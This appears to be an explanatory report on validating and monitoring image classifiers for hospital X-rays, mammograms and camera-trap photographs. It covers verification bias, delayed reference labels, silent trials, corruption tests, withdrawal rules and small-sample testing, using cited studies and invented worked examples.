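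The paper also reports that 99.95% of the X-rays left at normal priority would be free of cancer, but cancer is so rare that 99% of X-rays chosen at random would be too. Bramley and colleagues chose the 32 findings using the same data on which they measured performance, and they accept that the results are a calibration and not an independent validation. The authors include staff of Annalise.ai and of Sectra, whose platform ran the software. The evaluation is useful for predicting workload. With the 32 findings, radiologists would read about 23 prioritised X-rays for each cancer found, compared with 12 for the shortest list and 39 for the longest.

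### Finding the cases the classifier missed

Checking only the flagged images saves a lot of labelling but causes verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

Suppose a trial covers 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia.

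| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

The true sensitivity is 80%. If radiologists check only the 1,070 flagged X-rays, they will find 80 cases. The measured sensitivity will be 100%, because the classifier detected all of those cases. The measured specificity will be zero, because the classifier wrongly flagged every healthy patient they check.

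To estimate the number of missed cases, the radiologists also label a random tenth of the unflagged X-rays, or 893. On average, this sample will contain two cases of pneumonia. Each represents ten X-rays, so the estimate is 20 missed cases and the sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. More generally, the estimated number of missed cases is

M = Σ 1/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the missed cases in the sample and pᵢ is the probability that the team would select image i for labelling.

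This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. About one random sample in eight would contain no missed cases and give a sensitivity of 100%, while a sample with four would give 67%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found similar instability in a simulated screening study, where the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852 as the number of missed cases found varied from zero to four.

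The team can make the estimate more precise by sampling more heavily where missed cases are likely. Suppose 930 of the unflagged X-rays score just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 20 missed cases. The team labels half of these and gives each a weight of 2. It labels a tenth of the other 8,000 and gives each a weight of 10. This takes 1,265 labels and gives a standard error of about 8 missed cases, compared with about 11 for a simple random sample of the same size.

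In many hospitals, radiologists report every X-ray, so the unflagged images already have a label. But a radiologist can miss the same faint pneumonia that the classifier missed, and only patients who look ill are likely to get a CT scan that would reveal it. Scanning patients who seem healthy just for the trial may be unethical, so the team may have to rely on a panel of radiologists or on what happens to the patients later.

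### Waiting for the diagnosis

Some reference labels take months to arrive. Suppose a silent trial covers 10,000 mammograms, doctors find 60 cancers at screening, and the classifier has flagged 54 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%. Over the next year, another 20 of the women receive a cancer diagnosis, and the classifier had flagged six of them. Its estimated sensitivity falls to 60/80 = 75%, and six apparent false alarms turn out to be correct. Some of the 20 cancers may have developed after the screening, so experts should re-examine the original mammograms to see which were already visible.

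Many studies do not follow women for long enough. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, reports that only seven linked women with negative results to a cancer registry, while six counted only cancers found at screening. Elsewhere it states that 11 of the studies included cancers diagnosed between screenings, so it is unclear how many did.

*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest, and a hospital can base a provisional decision on it. For mammograms, this could be a biopsy result or an expert panel's opinion. The hospital should keep the hidden scores and recalculate the sensitivity when the registry data arrive.

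A label can also come too late to describe the patient at the time of the image. One of the Montreal models estimates how well the heart pumps, and its estimates were compared with an ultrasound scan done within seven days of the image. Kadoury and colleagues report that the model's measured performance was worse when the scan was done more than two days later. The heart may have changed in the meantime, so some of the apparent errors may have come from the reference scan rather than the model.

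### A pilot season for camera traps

A nature reserve can run the equivalent of a silent trial by testing the classifier on its new cameras for a season. The managers continue to count muntjac by their existing method and keep the classifier's results out of the official figures. If the classifier finds 10% fewer muntjac images than volunteers do in the same photographs, the managers can allow for that difference later instead of mistaking it for a decline in deer.

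The pilot should use the same cameras, file settings and upload software as the survey. The software might shrink the photographs, or a camera with the wrong date might label summer images as winter. The team should keep the empty frames, because wind-blown plants can trigger a camera thousands of times. The British classifier reported animals in 29.7% of supposedly empty photographs, a fault that such a pilot would have revealed within days.

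Experts then label all the flagged images and a random sample of the others, without seeing the classifier's answers. With 18,000 photographs and a prevalence of 1%, the classifier from the earlier example would flag about 1,940 and miss about 18 of the 180 that show muntjac. A random tenth of the unflagged photographs would contain only about two of those 18. Deer often stay in front of a camera for several shots, so the team can sample more heavily from photographs taken within a few minutes of a confirmed muntjac, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still sample from every camera, in case the classifier misses all the deer at one of them.

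The result applies only to animals that triggered a camera. If a new camera's motion sensor misses small deer, the classifier can have a sensitivity of 100% on the photographs while the survey still undercounts muntjac. Comparing the new cameras with an old one at the same spot for a few weeks would help reveal this.

### Other sites, seasons and users

A silent trial at one hospital is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform at another, even one nearby, because the scanners and patients may differ. A short trial can also miss seasonal changes. The Manchester run took place in June and July, so it included few winter chest infections. These can produce some of the same findings as cancer and would probably increase false alarms.

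A silent trial also cannot measure how people will respond to the output, because nobody sees it. Kadoury and colleagues describe a model that judges how well the right side of the heart is pumping. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. Both groups used the same model, so its accuracy alone could not have predicted these gains. In other cases, doctors might trust a wrong answer or get so used to ignoring false alarms that they overlook a real one.

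*High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent deployment can't directly establish whether a classifier reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. In Manchester, moving a fifth of the X-rays up the queue would delay some of the others, and Bramley and colleagues leave the effect on patients whose X-rays are delayed to future work. Measuring such effects requires a prospective interventional study, in which some clinicians or clinics use the output and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with outcomes elsewhere.

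Such studies are scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 approved products that analyse eye images. The reviewers found 131 studies of these products, of which 11 were interventional and one was a randomised trial. Seven products had no published evidence. The studies often described their methods so vaguely that the reviewers could not always tell whether a study was a silent trial.

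### What monitoring needs from the trial

Once clinicians see the output, it can influence their diagnoses, which makes independent labels harder to obtain. In Montreal, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at those where they disagree with the model, so this approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. The silent trial may therefore give the hospital its least biased baseline. That baseline should include the sensitivity, specificity and PPV for each scanner and patient group, the share of images flagged or rejected, and the distribution of scores.

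Some alarms don't need labels. If the classifier flagged 10.8% of X-rays during the trial and the hospital takes 300 a day, the classifier should flag about 32 a day, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 16 or more than 49. Real days vary more than this calculation assumes, so the hospital should adjust the limits using the daily counts from the trial. The file-format fault in Toronto, which made the model flag every scan, would have set off this alarm on the first day. Drift tests on the images can detect subtler changes.

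A drop in accuracy requires labels to confirm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is the baseline performance, M₁ the current performance and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The test assumes that the drop is tolerable unless the data show otherwise.

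That assumption can favour the classifier too much. Suppose the classifier found 324 of 360 pneumonia cases in the silent trial, a sensitivity of 90%, and τ is five percentage points. A later audit finds that it detected 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. The measured drop is twice the tolerated one, but the test gives p = 0.06, so it raises no alarm at the usual 5% level. If the hospital instead applied its original pass mark, which required a lower confidence limit of at least 85%, the classifier would fail, because the lower limit is now 74%. A hospital could use Dolin and colleagues' test to decide when to investigate, and the original pass mark to decide whether the classifier may stay in use.

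The rule for withdrawing a classifier should be written down before it goes live. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* recommends setting thresholds at which a clinic will withdraw a tool because of drift, bias or poor calibration. On Kadoury and colleagues' platform, a model goes back to silent mode for revalidation if its performance differs too much between patient groups, and if the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier state. They report no case in which this has happened. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models.

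Someone must also be responsible for applying the rule. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) warns that research teams often disband when a study ends and leave the model without an owner. The hospital should name a person who can switch the classifier off and make sure radiologists can do the work without it. The reserve could decide that volunteers will label a year's images themselves if the classifier's sensitivity is below 80% on that year's sample of expert-labelled photographs.

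## Choosing and combining the tests

No single test covers every change on a deployment list, so a hospital or reserve has to combine several. The table compares the six approaches.

| | Catalogue testing | Corruption testing | Raw-data simulation | Generated images | Unlabelled site images | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics and sensor | Where images exist | Blur and noise only | Noise and exposure; optics experimental | Devices in the generator's training data | Current devices | Current devices |
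| Processing | Where images exist | Roughly; compression well | Yes | Devices in the generator's training data | Current settings | Current settings |
| Population | Where images exist | No | No | Recorded attributes, such as sex | Current, cause unclear | Current |
| Prevalence | By calculation | By calculation | By calculation | By calculation | Estimated | Measured |
| Unseen classes | Where images exist | No | No | Hardly | Sometimes detected | Those that appear |
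| Time | Past changes | Future faults in image quality | Future processing updates | Hardly | Changes so far | Length of the trial |
| Realism | High | Low to moderate | High for processing | Moderate, needs checking | Very high | Very high |
| Data and labels | Labelled images from elsewhere | Any labelled images | Labelled raw images, the other device's processing | Labelled images, plus unlabelled ones from the target device | Site images, labelled reference set | Live images, expert labels |
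| Predictions checked on real data | Partly: model rankings often carry over | Yes, with mixed results | No | Yes, on two medical datasets | Yes: better for accuracy than for sensitivity | Measures performance directly |

Four of the tests handle prevalence only by calculation: the tester measures sensitivity and specificity, then works out the PPV for the new site.

The silent trial covers only the devices, patients and season present while it runs, but a corruption test can imitate the blur of a camera the reserve hasn't bought yet.

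Raw-data simulation follows the processing steps of a real camera, but no published experiment appears to have compared its predictions with results from a second real device. Generated X-rays have no such physical basis, but Stammel and colleagues did compare predictions based on them with results from real scanners. Oala and colleagues rate tests by whether the images are physically faithful and whether the tester can create new cases, and their own method meets both criteria. A buyer also needs to know whether a test has ever correctly predicted a real loss of performance.

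### Why corruption tests overstated one loss and understated another

Two studies of corruption testing seem to contradict each other. In Oala and colleagues' blood-cell experiment, medium-severity corruptions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while changes in simulated camera processing lowered it by two points. In Stammel and colleagues' study, corruptions such as blur and contrast changes mostly understated the classifiers' performance loss on images from another scanner.

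Both teams chose the severity without measuring a target device. These invented figures for one classifier show how much that matters.

| Blur severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 86% | 78% | 66% | 50% |

A tester who uses blur level 3 predicts a loss of 12 points. The real loss is one point if the new camera's blur matches level 1, and 24 points, twice the prediction, if it matches level 4.

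The two teams also used different effects. Four of Oala and colleagues' ten corruptions were types of noise, whereas Stammel and colleagues changed only gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. Stammel's team had trained its classifiers on images with altered colours and blur, so the classifiers may have learned to tolerate similar changes in the test, even though these were stronger than is typical in training.

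The studies differed even more in what they compared corruptions with. Oala and colleagues used changes in demosaicing, sharpening and denoising alone. Stammel and colleagues used real images from other scanners, which can differ in detector, processing and patients at once. A corruption test could easily overstate the effect of changing three software steps and understate the effect of replacing the whole scanner.

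Real changes also vary in size and direction. Classifiers trained on Philips X-rays did better on IDC images, but the five effects failed to reproduce this gain. The same fixed effects underestimated performance for this change of scanner and overestimated it for the reverse. For one mammography scanner, the Lorad Selenia, all five effects predicted the real change in AUC slightly better than the generated images did, with average errors of 0.004 to 0.006 compared with 0.007. The real change there was probably small, so a test that predicted almost no change was nearly right.

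The error sizes in the two studies aren't directly comparable either. Oala and colleagues measured accuracy, while the X-ray study used average precision, which is only about 0.02 to 0.06 for a random ranking at that prevalence of pneumonia.

These differences could explain both results, but neither study separates their effects. A direct test would measure the blur and noise of two real scanners, apply the difference to images from one scanner, and check whether the predicted loss moves closer to the actual loss.

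Until someone does this, a corruption score can show how sensitive a classifier is to a particular fault, at what severity its accuracy drops below the pass mark, and whether a new version has become more fragile. It should not be used to estimate accuracy at a new site, and a good average score is no reason to approve a classifier. In the title of their 2025 paper, *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues also call for tying each test to a stated requirement.

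### The hospital: approval for named devices

Quick tests should come first because they can rule out a classifier, or show which device needs the most labelled images, before anyone spends weeks labelling. Approval should depend on how well the classifier performs on labelled images from the site.

The hospital in the pneumonia example requires the lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity to be at least 85%. Suppose it has two X-ray rooms with the same type of fixed detector and one portable unit from another manufacturer. The results below are invented.

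| Test, in order | Fixed rooms | Portable unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Results from other hospitals with the same device | 276 of 300 cases found (92%) | None available |
| 2. Blur and noise matched to the device | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 89% | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% |
| 3. Accuracy estimated from unlabelled X-rays | 90% | 89% |
| 4. Confirmed cases from the hospital's archive | 328 of 360 found (91%) | 47 of 60 found (78%) |
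| 5. Silent trial | 10.9% of X-rays flagged | Not run |

The hospital would have stopped after the first test if the whole confidence interval for its own detector had been below 85%. The second and third tests are meant to show where labels are most needed, and can't approve or reject the classifier. Their results for the portable unit seem to conflict.

The test results are compatible because the tests measured different things. At a prevalence of 1%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 78% would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the hospital can learn almost nothing about missed cases from an accuracy estimate of 89%. It therefore has to find confirmed cases from the portable unit.

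In the fourth test, the 95% interval is about 88% to 94% for the fixed rooms, which meets the pass mark, but 66% to 87% for the portable unit, which doesn't. Pooling the devices would have hidden this failure, because the classifier found 375 of the 420 cases overall, and the lower limit for that result, 86%, meets the pass mark.

The silent trial checks the image feed and the workload. Before it begins, the hospital decides that no more than 2% of eligible X-rays may go missing and that the classifier should flag between 9% and 13%. In the first run, 6% of X-rays never reach the classifier because one room uses a different code for chest images. Staff correct the routing and restart the trial. In the second run, 0.4% go missing, and the classifier flags 981 of 9,000 X-rays. Of those flagged, 82 show pneumonia, which means about 11 false alarms for each case found. The hospital had judged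 a missed case to be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so it accepts this rate.

The hospital approves the classifier for adult, front-view X-rays from the two fixed rooms. The approval names the detector model and the version of its processing software, and the system withholds scores for images from any other device or version. Collecting more cases from the portable unit would probably only confirm that the classifier fails there. The hospital could ask the manufacturer for an improved classifier and test it on new cases.

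### The reserve: more labels before use

The reserve's managers want the whole 95% interval for sensitivity to be above 80%, and they plan to have people check every flagged photograph. These results are also invented.

At other reserves with the new camera model, the classifier finds 92 of 100 muntjac but labels 41 of 60 Chinese water deer as muntjac. These mislabels would ruin an automatic count, but here they mainly create extra work, provided that the volunteers can tell the two species apart. Recompressing old photographs at the new camera's setting lowers sensitivity by less than one percentage point, so the managers don't need to collect labels just to study compression. None of their early tests can represent the reserve's summer foliage.

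Volunteers then label a first batch of local photographs, 50 of which show muntjac. The classifier detects muntjac in 44 of these, or 88%. The photographs come in groups of five per camera, so with the correlation assumed earlier they provide only about as much information as 28 independent ones. The 95% interval is therefore about 71% to 96%, which is compatible with both a good classifier and an unacceptable one. The classifier detects muntjac in 29 of the 31 winter photographs and 15 of the 19 from early summer. The managers had feared that it would do worse in early summer, and the difference is in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

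They postpone approval and plan to label about 180 summer muntjac photographs from 36 cameras. These are equivalent to about 100 independent photographs, and a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about four times in five. The volunteers are still counting muntjac by hand during the pilot, so most of these labels take no extra work.

The managers decide in advance how many labelled photographs to use in the test. If they checked the result after every few photographs and stopped at the first pass, a weak classifier would have many chances to pass by luck. If the classifier fails, the volunteers continue counting by hand. The managers can use the labelled photographs to retrain it, but they will need fresh ones for the next test.

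Collecting more labels at the reserve is worthwhile because the first result was promising but uncertain. The portable X-ray unit had a poor result, and a larger sample would probably not change the decision.

### Published frameworks

Several recent medical frameworks recommend combinations of tests. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, propose four steps:

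1. Validate the classifier on local data, with separate results for each scanner and protocol where feasible.
2. If performance is inadequate, consider adjusting the threshold or restricting use.
3. Monitor the classifier continuously after deployment.
4. Give oversight to a team that includes radiologists, physicists and data scientists.

The article distinguishes local validation, which it says every hospital should do, from retraining, which will almost always require the vendor's involvement and regulatory review. Whether a hospital may change the threshold depends on the product and the hospital's own rules. The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the framework.

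Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues developed a 46-item checklist from experience at one NHS trust, mainly with a fracture detector and a prostate MRI tool (*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, 2026). They then applied it retrospectively to the same two deployments. The table shows how fully each deployment met four of the checklist's eight groups of requirements when it began.

| Requirements | Fracture detector | Prostate MRI tool |
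|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring and rules for stopping | 40% | 20% |

The trust had completed its data-protection work but had few rules for detecting drift or suspending a tool. Staff who knew the deployments assigned the checklist scores, without independent raters. Adesuyi and colleagues say the checklist still needs prospective validation, and they don't give a score above which a hospital can safely go ahead with deployment.

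Other frameworks recommend similar evidence. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) calls for external data, stress tests, and validation on later or prospectively collected data. For tissue slides, *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* also calls for separate results for each scanner type and stain. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) distinguishes retrospective testing, shadow mode, a pilot in which the tool assists staff, and routine use.

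Support for these combinations comes mostly from expert agreement. FUTURE-AI, a guideline described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, contains 30 practices from 117 experts in 50 countries. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that most of the frameworks it reviewed include validation or evaluation, but agreement among frameworks doesn't show that following them prevents failures.

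*ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends local validation even for tools that carry the CE mark required for sale in the EU, and rates the evidence for this as "moderate". The rating covers testing on local images but not any particular sequence of tests. None of these publications appears to compare failure rates between hospitals that follow a framework and those that don't.

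### Testing with a few hundred labels

A small clinic can start by asking the manufacturer for published results, although there may be none. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial radiology products, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. Awais and Rehman suggest that departments without data scientists should at least define the intended use, assemble a representative local test set, compare the classifier's answers with those of radiologists or another accepted reference, and check the results on their main scanners.

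*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a test for community hospitals that lack the funding and physics facilities of academic centres. The test measures how sensitive a lung-nodule detector is to changes in CT settings. It can identify risky settings, but the hospital still needs some labelled images of its own.

Because pneumonia is rare, a clinic that can label only 300 X-rays should deliberately include pneumonia cases rather than choose every image at random. It could label 100 confirmed cases and 200 randomly chosen X-rays without pneumonia, as in the split described earlier. If the classifier is right on 90% of each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 94% for sensitivity and 85% to 93% for specificity. Labeling all 300 images would take a radiologist ten hours at two minutes per image.

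The clinic can save some of that time with an early stopping rule. For example, it could first test the classifier on 30 confirmed cases and reject it if it misses eight or more.

| True sensitivity | Chance of rejection after 30 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 49% |
| 60% | 96% |

The rule almost never rejects a good classifier and nearly always rejects a very bad one. A mediocre one passes about half the time, so passing this stage only justifies labeling the remaining cases.

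A conservation group could use the classifier for a narrower task, such as discarding empty photographs, and have people identify the animals in the rest. To check for animals discarded by mistake, volunteers could look at 300 randomly chosen discarded photographs. If they find no animals and the photographs are independent, the group can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the discarded photographs contain an animal.

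That may be good enough for common species but not for rare ones. If the classifier discards 9,000 of 10,000 photographs, up to 90 of the discarded ones could contain animals. Muntjac appear in only about 100 of the 10,000, so most of the muntjac photographs could be among those discarded. The group would need to either check many more discarded photographs before relying on the muntjac count or continue to look at every photograph. Looking at all 10,000 would take a little over eight hours at three seconds each.

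Small organisations can also share the work. Several clinics with the same scanner model could combine their confirmed cases, as long as they report each clinic's results separately and agree on what counts as pneumonia. Reserves with the same camera model could do this too, and their labels would then cover more cameras.

Whoever labels the images should keep them out of training and save them for later tests. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues recommend that institutions keep their own benchmark sets for ongoing monitoring. They studied software that outlines anatomical structures, but a clinic can likewise run each updated classifier on its 300 stored X-rays at almost no cost. If the clinic replaces its X-ray detector, it will need new images, because all the stored ones came from the old detector.
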